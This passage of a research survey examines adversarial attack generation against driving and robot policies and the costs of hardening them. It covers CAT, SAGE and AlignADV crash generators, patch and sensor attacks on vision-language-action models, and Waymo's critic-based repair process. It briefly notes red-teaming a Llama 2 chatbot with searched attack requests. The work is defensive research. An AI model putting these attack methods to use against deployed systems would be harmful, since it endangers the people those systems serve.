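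Quality diversity search can also be used to attack a model again after retraining. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot, Llama 2, on the requests their search had found, then ran the whole search again. The second search had a substantially lower attack success rate after 2,000 rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also reports this result. Q-DIG and Q-DEG build on this work, but neither team reran its search on a retrained robot policy. For Q-DEG, this would have taken another 3,200 simulated runs per retrained policy, as many as the original search.

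## Experiments that retrain driving policies on generated crashes

Some researchers attack a driving policy repeatedly during training, searching for new crashes as the policy changes. *CAT* (Closed-loop Adversarial Training; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this method, which three later studies use as a baseline.

All four studies replay nine-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. Each study chose its own recordings, so their crash rates are not directly comparable.

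### How the training loop works

CAT repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The program picks a recording at random and chooses one vehicle near the ego vehicle as the attacker.
2. A network trained to predict real traffic looks at the first second and proposes 32 paths that the attacker could take over the next eight, each with a probability.
3. The program compares each path with the ego vehicle's last five runs in the same recording and picks the path with the highest score.
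4. The simulator restarts the recording. The attacker follows the chosen path while the policy drives.
5. Reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) adjusts the policy. The policy gains reward for progress and loses it for hitting a vehicle or leaving the road.
6. The program stores the new run, so the next attack on this recording targets the policy's recent driving.

The score for path i is

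score_i = p_i · Σ e_j · c_ij,

summed over the recent runs j. Here p_i is the probability of the path in real traffic, and e_j is the probability of the policy driving as it did in run j. The last term, c_ij, is 0 if the two vehicles never touch and 0.99^k if they first touch at time step k. With ten steps per second, a collision after one second counts 0.90 and one after eight seconds counts 0.45, because predictions become less reliable further ahead. The loop is a practical version of the min-max objective, with p_i there to keep the attacker's driving plausible.

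Training on generated crashes works only if the program can generate attacks quickly. In a test on 100 recordings, a policy trained on ordinary traffic crashed in 14% of them as recorded and in 69% when CAT's attacks were added. An earlier generator, STRIVE, caused crashes in 66%, but needed about 153 seconds per attack, compared with 3.3 for CAT. Training involves thousands of runs, so generating the attacks with STRIVE would have taken days.

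### What CAT achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained four kinds of policy on 400 recordings and tested them on 100 others. The first trained only on recorded traffic. The second trained against attacks built by simple rules, which send a car across the ego vehicle's route. The third trained on a fixed set of crashes, aimed at the path of the human driver in the recording, and the fourth trained on crashes that CAT kept regenerating. The table gives the percentage of runs with a crash and the average percentage of the route completed.

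| Training traffic | Ordinary: crashes | Ordinary: route completed | Adversarial: crashes | Adversarial: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.89 | 72.91 | 43.33 | 63.48 |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.61 | 62.42 | 30.31 | 56.68 |
| Fixed crashes | 17.15 | 68.89 | 36.96 | 63.48 |
| Adaptive crashes | 13.43 | 72.47 | 28.15 | 67.62 |

Adaptive training cut crashes by about a third in both kinds of traffic and barely changed how much of the route the policy completed in ordinary traffic. The fixed set produced a little over 40% of that reduction. (Two of the completion rates in adversarial traffic are identical, as are their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.)

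For the adversarial test, CAT generated new attacks against each finished policy, using recordings that the policy had not trained on. Most of the robot studies had no such test. The attacks were mild, because CAT used the same method as in training and had only 32 paths to choose from. Even so, the best policy crashed in more than a quarter of the runs.

### Whether the crashes need to adapt

Unlike the fixed crashes in CAT's experiment, the adaptive ones both changed during training and targeted the policy instead of a human driver. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Adv-BMT*, using CAT and their own generator.

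Adv-BMT adds a new car to a traffic recording and chooses the time, angle and speed of a collision. It then uses a network that predicts traffic in reverse to generate the car's path to the collision. Simple rules reject cars that hardly move or turn impossibly sharply.

The researchers trained policies on 500 recordings, with one generated crash for each, and repeated the training with eight random seeds. They tested the policies on 100 other recordings and on 100 crashes that Adv-BMT generated from those recordings. The figures are again percentages.

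| Training crashes | Ordinary: crashes | Ordinary: route completed | Adversarial: crashes | Adversarial: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 72 | 30 | 60 |
| CAT, fixed | 14 | 71 | 29 | 62 |
| CAT, adaptive | 10 | 74 | 22 | 63 |
| Adv-BMT, fixed | 11 | 73 | 25 | 63 |
| Adv-BMT, adaptive | 9 | 74 | 22 | 63 |

Adapting the crashes helped more with CAT than with Liu and colleagues' own generator. A fixed set of CAT's crashes hardly lowered the crash rate in adversarial traffic, while adaptive ones brought it down to 22%. With their own generator, adapting the crashes lowered the rate from 25% to 22%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement from adaptive generation as slight, which is true of their generator but not of CAT.

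The likely explanation is that some generators produce more varied crashes than others. When Liu and colleagues asked for six attacks on the same recording, CAT produced nearly the same one each time, while Adv-BMT produced different collisions. An adaptive generator varies its attacks as the policy changes, so it can make up for the lack of variety in a fixed set. A developer who already has a varied set of crashes might therefore gain little from regenerating them, and skipping that step would save a lot of computing.

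### How a policy learns to crawl

The policy trained on CAT's rule-based attacks crashed less often in ordinary traffic than one trained on recordings alone, but it completed about 10 percentage points less of the route. Zhang and colleagues call this policy over-conservative.

Unavoidable crashes are one possible cause, since they penalise every response equally. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that training on them either makes a policy overly cautious or collapses.

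The design of the attacks probably adds to the problem. The attacker follows a path chosen before the run and doesn't adjust if the ego vehicle arrives late. A policy can therefore avoid many attacks, including some that no last-second manoeuvre would avoid, by driving slowly from the start. The rewards may also favour braking over swerving, since CAT's settings deduct 1 point for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road. Because the reward depends on progress, a stationary car gets none, so policies are more likely to crawl than to stop completely.

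The crash rate alone can't show any of this, because a parked car also has few crashes. Route completion helps, but it can also drop because the car crashes or leaves the road. If crashes and route completion both drop, caution is a likely reason. Average speed in ordinary traffic is a more direct measure. Testers could also record how long the car stands still with a clear road ahead and how often other vehicles hit it from behind.

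### A generator with a dial

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, did report speed. Their generator, SAGE, lets the user choose how hostile the other car should be. They fine-tuned two copies of the traffic-prediction network that CAT uses, training each on pairs of paths to favor the better one. Any path that stayed on the road and obeyed its markings ranked above any that did not. For one copy, the ranking of acceptable paths gave 90% of the weight to causing a crash and 10% to realistic driving. For the other, the weights were reversed.

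SAGE then mixes the two networks' weights,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_hostile,

so that λ = 0 gives the realistic copy and λ = 1 the hostile one. No retraining is needed for the settings in between. Against a car that simply repeated its recorded path, SAGE caused a crash 16% of the time at the mildest setting, 50% at the middle one and 76% at the most hostile. CAT managed 95%, but with far more illegal line crossings and strange movements, such as spinning on the spot. Against a trained policy that could react, the two were almost equal, at 28% for SAGE and 30% for CAT. Much of CAT's advantage therefore disappeared once the ego vehicle could respond.

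For the driving experiment, the team used 300 recordings for training and 70 for testing. Attacks became more hostile as training went on, and the share of runs containing them rose from 10% at first to 90% by the halfway point. The adversarial traffic in the next table came from SAGE at its most hostile setting. Speed is relative to the policy trained only on recorded traffic, and all figures are percentages.

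| Training traffic | Ordinary: crashes | Ordinary: route completed | Ordinary: speed | Adversarial: crashes | Adversarial: route completed | Adversarial: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 23 | 72 | 100 | 44 | 62 | 100 |
| Rule-based attacks | 13 | 63 | 66 | 33 | 50 | 68 |
| CAT | 18 | 67 | 80 | 37 | 58 | 78 |
| SAGE | 16 | 77 | 103 | 31 | 69 | 102 |

The policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed least often in ordinary traffic, but it drove a third slower than the policy trained without attacks. SAGE's policy was the only attack-trained policy that did not slow down, though it crashed slightly more often in ordinary traffic than the rule-based one.

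The result for CAT is harder to interpret. In this study, its policy drove 20% slower in ordinary traffic and completed 5 points less of the route than the policy trained without attacks. CAT's own paper, Liu and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues all found that adaptive CAT training reduced route completion little or not at all. None of those three papers reports speed, so they don't show whether CAT usually slows a policy down. Some of the people who worked on SAGE also worked on the 2026 study.

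It is also unclear how much of SAGE's advantage comes from more realistic attacks. Its training schedule, which starts with few, mild attacks, could by itself keep a new policy from learning to drive very slowly. The paper's ablation tests, which remove or replace parts of the method, cover the generator but not the schedule.

### Crashes from a different generator

A policy trained on crashes from one generator might learn to avoid only the kinds of crashes that generator produces. Nie and colleagues checked for this by testing each policy on crashes from all three generators. The table gives crash rates in percent.

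| Training traffic | SAGE's crashes | CAT's crashes | Rule-based crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| CAT | 37 | 30 | 39 |
| SAGE | 31 | 31 | 33 |

The policy trained on each generator's crashes handled those crashes better than the other policies did, although SAGE's policy nearly matched CAT's on CAT's crashes. Training on CAT reduced the crash rate by almost 16 percentage points on CAT's crashes, but by only about 7 on each of the other two sets. Testing only on CAT's crashes would have made the reduction look about twice as large as it was on the other sets. Training on SAGE reduced the crash rate by 13 to 15 points on every set.

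This is the best evidence in the four studies that training on generated crashes can help with crashes from another source. But the sources are closely related. SAGE is a fine-tuned version of CAT's traffic predictor, and all three generators make one car drive into the ego vehicle. The test set also has only 70 recordings, so a single crash changes the crash rate by 1.4 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested policies trained on other generators' crashes on Adv-BMT's crashes, but did not test Adv-BMT's policies on other generators' crashes. Adaptive CAT training and Adv-BMT training both scored 22%, but the CAT policy was facing unfamiliar crashes and the Adv-BMT policy was not, so the equal scores understate how well adaptive CAT training did. Mei and colleagues don't say which generator made their adversarial test.

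These tests would not reveal weaknesses unrelated to collisions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) criticises attackers that seek only crashes, because the policy can overfit to certain collisions and still fail in other ways, such as driving off the road. Its attacker, ADV-0, tries to lower the policy's whole reward, which covers safety, progress and comfort. Such an attacker could also exploit an overly cautious policy, since making it stop unnecessarily would lower its reward.

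### Keeping the crashes solvable

An attacker can drive realistically and still cause a crash that the ego vehicle can't avoid, for example by pulling out at the last moment. Stress testers changed the search's reward to exclude unavoidable crashes, while Mei and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the generator.

They first ran a rule-based expert driver against the generated attacks and counted an attack as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of the route. They then fine-tuned CAT's traffic predictor to prefer solvable attacks, much as SAGE's developers had trained theirs to prefer legal ones. Unsolvable attacks fell from 606 to 20, while the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the remaining attacks were still dangerous.

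The 606 unsolvable crashes were about 4% of the attacks, which seems too few to ruin a policy, but the share that a policy met in training could have been much higher. The totals match 32 possible paths in each of 480 recordings, and training uses the path most likely to cause a crash, not a random one.

The expert is also an imperfect test of whether a crash is avoidable. It is given the exact positions of every other vehicle for the next few seconds, so it can handle situations that a policy with ordinary sensors could not. But it responds to danger only by braking or, when a car approaches from behind, by accelerating, so it may reject crashes that a driver could avoid by swerving.

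The second part of the method, called AlignADV, chooses which scenarios to practise. A separate network estimates the probability p̂ that the current policy will succeed in a scenario, and the program picks scenarios in proportion to

1 − p̂.

A scenario with an estimated 20% chance of success therefore comes up four times as often as one with an 80% chance. The network bases its estimate on how the policy steers and brakes in 149 standard situations, and on what the policy would do in situations from an earlier run of the same scenario. Its predictions were correct about 73% of the time overall, and 88.5% of the time in the tenth of cases where it rated failure most likely.

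Q-DIG, the search for difficult robot instructions, used p(1 − p) instead, which favours tasks that the robot completes half the time. AlignADV's formula gives the most weight to scenarios that the driving policy has the least chance of passing. This weighting would be a poor choice if the generator still produced many unsolvable crashes, so the second part of the method depends on the first.

Mei and colleagues trained on 382 recordings and tested on 98. The table shows percentages.

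| Training traffic | Ordinary: crashes | Ordinary: route completed | Adversarial: crashes | Adversarial: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 18.65 | 73.69 | 40.31 | 65.77 |
| CAT | 15.95 | 75.73 | 35.77 | 67.68 |
| Solvable crashes, random choice | 14.79 | 77.84 | 33.27 | 70.10 |
| Solvable crashes, chosen by predicted success | 11.80 | 79.30 | 31.37 | 71.66 |

Making the crashes solvable lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points in ordinary traffic and 2.5 points in adversarial traffic. These differences could be due to chance, because results varied by about 1 to 3 points between training runs. The steady rise in route completion is better evidence that solvable crashes help, because unsolvable ones should harm completion most.

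Choosing scenarios by predicted success lowered the crash rate by another 3.0 points in ordinary traffic and 1.9 points in adversarial traffic. Two simpler methods, choosing by a fixed measure of difficulty or by the policy's past results, did no better than random choice in ordinary traffic and did worse in adversarial traffic.

The paper's headline result is that AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16% (564,274 steps versus 950,002). The 16% threshold favors AlignADV, because CAT's crash rate was still 15.95% at the end of training. The step counts also leave out the simulation needed beforehand to test attacks with the expert and to train the network that predicts success.

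Near misses could supply solvable examples without an expert, because someone avoided the crash, even if it was the other driver. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that training on near misses together with crashes improved safety by 90% in the best case.

### How far these policies are from commercial ones

The policy in CAT's experiments is much simpler than the software in a commercial vehicle. It receives 72 simulated laser distance readings with a range of 50 metres, the car's speed, heading and steering, and the direction of the next two points on the route. It outputs one number for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The three later studies train the same kind of policy with the same learning algorithm.

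The policy in what Zhang and colleagues call end-to-end driving receives only simulated distances, not camera images. It can't mistake a lorry for the sky or miss a stop sign, so training it on generated crashes can't repair such errors. NVIDIA describes developers generating new weather, lighting and obstacles to train and test vehicles, but changes in lighting wouldn't affect this policy.

ADV-0 comes somewhat closer to commercial practice, because its developers also applied it to motion planners, which output a planned path instead of steering commands. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that both kinds of system became better at handling dangers they had not trained on.

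The small policies also drive badly, and after the best training in each study they still crashed in 9% to 16% of ordinary nine-second recordings. Some of these crashes may not be their fault, because most of the other cars follow their recorded paths and will not brake for a vehicle that drives more slowly than the original driver did. A policy this weak can improve a lot with almost any extra practice in difficult traffic. A commercial system that rarely crashes has less to gain, and its developers would need a far larger test to tell whether retraining helped. Even if a policy drove all 98 of Mei and colleagues' test recordings without a crash, the rule of three would only put its crash rate below about 3% per recording.

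## When training against attacks makes a robot perform worse

Training a policy to resist attacks can make it worse at its ordinary tasks. The drop in performance was negligible for Shi and colleagues' walking controller and 2 to 7 points for the VLAs trained on Q-DEG's scenes. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues found a much larger drop in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021). They used networks far smaller than a VLA, but they also gave a general argument for why the drop occurs.

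### Three kinds of error

Two robots can have the same accuracy even if one misreads an occasional camera frame and carries on while the other goes wrong in every narrow corridor. Lechner and colleagues therefore classify errors by where they occur. Let L(y, f(x)) be the loss when the network f receives input x and the correct output is y, and let η be the highest acceptable loss.

- **Transient error:** the loss exceeds η at one input but stays below η at every other input within a small distance ε.
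- **Systematic error:** the loss exceeds η at every input, as when a robot always steers too far left.
- **Conditional error:** the average loss exceeds η inside some region of inputs and is below η outside it.

### Protecting a region of inputs

Ordinary adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood around each training example. Lechner and colleagues generalise this to safety-domain training, in which an engineer can protect any region of inputs and specify the correct output there. For example, the robot must not drive forward when its laser scanner detects something close in front. The training objective is

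min over θ of [ (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σ max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x)) ].

The first term is the average loss on the n training examples. The second is the average of the worst loss in each of the k protected regions Dⱼ, where the required output is zⱼ. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

A program can search a region for the worst input by trial, but it may not find it. It can also calculate an upper limit on the loss across the region and train the network to lower that limit. A low enough limit proves that the network is safe throughout the region, but the limit may be much higher than the true worst loss.

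Training continues until the worst loss in any protected region is at most a chosen value, δ. Lechner and colleagues then prove that

average loss inside the protected regions ≤ average loss outside them.

Inside the regions, no loss exceeds δ, so the average loss cannot either. For inputs outside the regions, they assume that the average training loss is at least δ and that the loss on new data is no lower than the training loss. They also assume that the regions are bounded and that no training example contradicts the output required in its region.

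The theorem is weaker than it may appear because it compares one network's loss on two sets of inputs, not a hardened network's loss with an ordinary one's. The inequality could therefore hold even if hardening had reduced the loss everywhere. The result also follows mostly from the assumption about training loss.

To argue that hardening adds errors, Lechner and colleagues also assume that performance on one input doesn't depend on distant inputs and that retraining alone adds no errors. They conclude that the new errors tend to lie just outside the protected regions. (The printed inequality puts them far away, which is probably a misprint.) The assumption that retraining alone adds no errors may not hold for large networks.

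### The carrier robot

Lechner and colleagues tested the argument on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. A network turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven commands, such as stay or drive forward. The team trained one version with no safety rule and three with increasingly strict rules, using the method that gives a proof. They then ran each version through seven standard scenarios, including a narrow hallway and a route around boxes.

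| Safety level | When the robot must not drive forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the ordinary controller completed every scenario. But the researchers found a laser scan that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The hardened controllers provably cannot make that mistake in the protected regions.

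The failures at levels 1 and 2 happened only while the robot was driving forward, which fits the prediction of conditional errors near the border. But the paper doesn't separate robots that hit something from robots that stopped, and stopping outside a hallway is much less dangerous than driving into a wall. With only seven scenarios, chance could explain the difference between seven and five, but not the steady decline to zero.

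The size of the protected regions is probably one reason performance drops so much. At level 2, one reading has to be short and the other 540 can take any combination of values up to 3 metres. Hardly any of those combinations could occur in a real room, but the network has to produce a safe output for all of them.

A second network recognised the hand gestures that switch the robot's following mode on and off. Here the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to ε on a scale of 0 to 255. Over the seven scenarios, the ordinary network and the one trained with ε = 1 each misread two gestures in a way that changed the robot's mode, while the one trained with ε = 2 misread 18. These errors occurred in every scenario, so Lechner and colleagues classify them as transient.

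Training against attacks made the gesture networks perform worse and gave them very little protection. Even on their own training images, they classified only 52% (ε = 1) and 32.5% (ε = 2) correctly under attack, while a network that always answered "idle" would have scored about 45%. The team had retrained only the last few layers, which may have left the network unable to learn the task. The result is better evidence that this attempt at hardening failed than that successful hardening hurts performance.

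### The follow-up with 456 models

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 models on three tasks and tried five techniques: larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, different training settings, and a method that also disturbs the network's weights during training.

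In the driving task, a network trained on images from summer and winter steered a simulated car using camera input. The team ran each model 100 times in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night) and counted how often the car left the road. Most of the ordinarily trained models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. No model given strong adversarial training drove safely, even in summer and winter, though the larger network and the transformer did best.

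No adversarially trained model handled autumn or night conditions well. This is the most worrying result for a developer, because these conditions occur without any attack. Training the networks to ignore tiny changes to every pixel did not help them with large, natural changes, and made most of them worse at handling those changes.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". Elsewhere in the paper, they compare the loss with the small improvements that the five techniques brought, which is a different claim and fits their results better. In the gesture task, robustness rose by far more points than accuracy fell:

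| Gesture network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | Adversarial, ε = 8, with disturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different sets of images. Hardening did not reduce the large transformer's accuracy. Compared with the best ordinary network, the hardened transformer was about 5 points less accurate without an attack and 89 points more accurate under attack. The researchers measured robustness with a fast attack, so a stronger attack might lower the 89.7% figure. They estimate that this robot needs more than 90% validation accuracy to work acceptably, so even the best hardened network may not be good enough.

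Hardening with a proof still reduced accuracy substantially. The safety rules lowered the laser network's accuracy by around 10 points, while making the network up to 16 times larger added only a few. No network with a proof reached the 80% that the team considered necessary.

### Attacks on cameras and microphones

Later studies mostly harden robots against more limited changes than a worst-case adjustment of every pixel. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) covers eight physical attacks on VLA sensors, six on cameras and two on microphones, and tests four VLAs. The researchers recorded or modelled the effects of lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound, then reproduced them in the LIBERO simulator.

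To harden the VLAs, the researchers trained them first on ordinary data, then on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained one of the six camera attacks. OpenVLA's average success rate under medium-strength camera attacks rose from 27.7% to 50.9%, while its success rate in ordinary runs fell from 76.5% to 73.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 86.6% to 95.8% under attack and fell by less than a percentage point in ordinary runs.

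Lu and colleagues put the loss in ordinary performance at about 3%. The loss averaged 1.4 points across all four models and all four groups of LIBERO tasks, but π0 lost 7.8 points on the longest tasks. After training, OpenVLA still succeeded in only about 16% of runs with interference that splices images together.

The tests of this defence were easy. The researchers used the same six kinds of attack as in training and did not search for new settings that would defeat the hardened models. They also tested it only in simulation, where the attacks seem to have been too mild. Even at the strongest settings, the original π0 completed about 75% of its simulated tasks under camera attacks. On a real arm, it completed a block-moving task in all ten attempts without an attack, but in only 11 of 60 under attack. For π0, the simulated and physical results therefore differ widely, although Lu and colleagues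 describe the two sets of results as strongly aligned.

### Patches that cover part of the image

An adversarial patch changes only a small part of the image, so a network can learn to ignore it without losing fine detail elsewhere. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) retrained only OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same internal description of a scene with and without a patch, while keeping its original description of clean images. The failure rate under their own attack fell from 100% to about 66%, while the failure rate without an attack rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

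In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested Xu and colleagues' hardened model against a different attack, a patch they designed to draw the attention of the parts of the network that choose the robot's movements. The model failed 96.6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the encoder to keep that attention where it would be without a patch. The trained model failed only 28.6% of the time, even against a patch redesigned to attack it. Training raised the failure rate without an attack from 23.2% to 23.5%. Redesigning the patch made this a proper test of the defence, but the new patch had the same aim the defence was built to block, and an attacker with a different aim might do better.

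The loss in ordinary performance stayed small because part of the training keeps the encoder close to the original. When Zhang and colleagues removed that part, ordinary failures on one group of tasks rose from 14.4% to 31.6%. They also tested the full method on a real arm, where success with a printed patch in view rose from 23% to 65%. They don't report how the hardened policy performed on the real arm without a patch, so the training's effect on ordinary performance there is unknown.

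A separate detector avoids retraining. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes one that checks for patches while the robot runs. The detector raised OpenVLA's success rate under four patch attacks from nearly zero to between 42% and 75%. The success rate without an attack changed by no more than 3 percentage points.

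### Noise, bad wording and other disturbances

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained π0 to withstand a wider range of problems, including faulty camera pixels, motor errors and awkward instructions. The training program repeatedly picks the input disturbance that is currently most harmful. It also adds the worst pixel noise it can find, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The average success rate across 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while the success rate without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%.

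Guo and colleagues tested the finished policy on ordinary camera faults, not on worst-case pixel noise, so their result doesn't directly contradict Lechner's follow-up, even though the 8-step limit matches the strongest training there. They show that this kind of training need not ruin a VLA, but they don't show that it produces the resistance Lechner and colleagues wanted.

The choice of disturbances mattered. A version trained on randomly chosen ones averaged 61.8%, slightly worse than the version with no hardening, and also lost 1.2 points in ordinary runs.

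In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the loss of performance by changing the order of training. They trained each VLA to withstand disturbed instructions, then disturbed images, and finished with ordinary data only. Success under ordinary conditions fell by 1.0 percentage point for OpenVLA and 0.75 for OpenVLA-OFT, and rose by 2.75 for π0. OpenVLA's success with the kinds of disturbed instructions used in training rose from 47.1% to 68.1%, but its success with image disturbances it had not trained on hardly changed.

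Xie and colleagues argue that clean and disturbed inputs change the network in conflicting ways during training, so it should learn from them separately. But training on both mixed together worked nearly as well, coming within about 3 points on every group of disturbances. On a real arm, the hardened policy succeeded in six of ten ordinary attempts at one task, compared with eight before hardening, and in all ten at another task, the same as before. Ten attempts per task are too few to show whether hardening made the policy worse.

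### When the cost is worth paying

Suppose hardening lowers ordinary success by c points and raises success under attack by g points. If a share s of runs involves an attack, overall success improves when s · g is greater than (1 − s) · c, which means when

s > c / (c + g).

The table applies this to the VLA results. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Policy | Ordinary success | Success under attack or disturbance | Break-even share |
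|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 76.5 → 73.7 | 27.7 → 50.9 | 11 |
| Lu and colleagues | π0 | 94.2 → 91.8 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 49 |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 74.7 → 73.3 | 0 → 34.2 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 76.8 → 76.5 | 0 → 71.4 | Under 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | π0 | 96.0 → 95.5 | 62.6 → 76.6 | 3 |
| Xie and colleagues (instructions) | OpenVLA | 70.3 → 69.3 | 47.1 → 68.1 | 5 |

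The sensor defence would do more good than harm for π0 only if attackers interfered with about half of all runs, because π0 already resisted the simulated attacks. Guo and colleagues' training is easier to justify, because camera faults and badly worded requests happen without an attacker and could plausibly affect more than 3% of runs. Few robots will encounter a specially designed patch that often. A developer might still accept a small loss in performance to protect against one, because an attack could injure someone and the formula gives an injury the same weight as a dropped bowl.

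Hardening a robot against attacks makes it perform much worse when the protection has to cover every possible input in a large region, especially if it must be proven, and when a small network has to withstand worst-case changes to every pixel. The loss is much smaller when the changes are limited to a patch, a set of realistic faults, a force or the wording of an instruction, provided the training is also designed to preserve ordinary behaviour. The carrier robot's training included ordinary data and its performance still suffered, so including such data does not guarantee a small loss.

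None of these five VLA studies measured resistance to worst-case changes to every pixel, so it is still unknown how much ordinary performance a large VLA would lose by gaining that resistance. Most of their ordinary tests also used familiar simulated tasks. The driving models in Lechner's follow-up did worst in conditions missing from their training, so a hardened VLA could do well on LIBERO and still perform worse than before in an unfamiliar kitchen.

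## What developers and test engineers say they do with failures

The retraining experiments used research policies, so they don't show whether companies retrain their own products on the failures they find. Some companies have published descriptions of how they develop their systems, and researchers have interviewed and surveyed engineers, usually without naming them or their employers. A company knows its own process best, but it has a commercial reason to describe that process favorably. Anonymous engineers have less reason to do so, though researchers can rarely check what they say.

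### One failure at Waymo

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a process built on three AI systems: the driver, a simulator, and a critic that reviews the driving and flags what went wrong. Suppose a Waymo car brakes too late when another vehicle cuts across several lanes of a motorway. By the company's account, the failure would then go through these steps:

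1. The critic finds the late braking in the car's logs. Riders and local communities can also report bad driving, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).
2. Waymo labels the recorded data automatically and generates a better response to the same event, such as braking earlier.
3. The better response becomes training data for the driver.
4. The retrained driver goes through simulation, where the critic checks that the fix works.
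5. Waymo releases the new version only once its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk".

The failure is therefore used in training as well as in a regression test, which engineers store and rerun on every new version. The critic also helps build test sets automatically, but Waymo does not explain how it separates the events used for testing from those used for training.

Engineers can also create many test scenarios from one recorded event. In a post about its newest simulator, Waymo (2026) describes continuing a recorded drive along a different route, rearranging the other road users, and changing the weather or time of day with a written prompt. One published clip begins with a real encounter with a car going the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar images. Variations like these test a repair much better than an exact replay of the failure does. Waymo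 does not say how many variations a repair has to pass, or whether anyone searches again for failures in the retrained driving system.

The critic flags failures, supplies rewards and penalties when the driver trains by trial and error in simulation, and then evaluates the result. Waymo writes that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But the driver, simulator and critic all come from the same foundation model, so if that model cannot recognise a hazard, the driver may mishandle it, the simulator may leave it out and the critic may miss it. Rider complaints are a partly independent check, although riders will not notice every near miss.

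### What Waymo's figures measure

| Step | Figure that Waymo gives | Figure that would show how well the step works |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | The critic reviews millions of road miles a week | Share of failures that the critic misses |
| Simulation | Tens of billions of simulated miles | How often simulated failures also happen on the road |
| Retraining | None | Share of failures fixed, and number of new ones introduced |
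| Release | None | Share of new versions that the safety framework rejects |

The middle column shows how much work was done. A critic that reviews a million miles is of little use if it misses most of the failures in them.

Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This is evidence that the whole service is safe, but it is weak evidence about the repair process, because the sensors, maps and original training could account for much of the difference. Comparing successive versions of the driving system on the same roads would provide better evidence about the repairs.

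Waymo's cars also carry a guardrail, a separate AI system that checks each planned path against traffic law and the limits of physics. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, justifies this design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo gives no figures for how often the guardrail intervenes or how often it does so unnecessarily. Both figures matter because one guardrail in the household robot tests caught most attacks but also blocked most safe tasks.

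Waymo has commercial reasons to give this account. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after Waymo's cars had killed pets. Thirumalai was arguing against rivals that rely on a single end-to-end network, and Axios points out that Waymo's head start is worth more if there is no shortcut. The account may still be true, but Waymo chose which parts of its process to describe.

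Another robotaxi developer, Waabi, reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator. The score is meant to reflect how closely a car's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that other companies do not share similar measurements. Waabi designed the scoring method itself. As with the world models for robots, a high average can hide large errors in the few scenes where the car fails.

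### Google DeepMind's robots

Google DeepMind's model cards, the short documents it publishes with its models, give less detail about repairs. The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for an earlier model that runs on the robot itself, mentions building on automated red teaming to improve safety and links to work by Majumdar and colleagues on predicting failures from edited photographs. They repaired a research policy, though, so their results do not show that failures in a product also lead to new training data.

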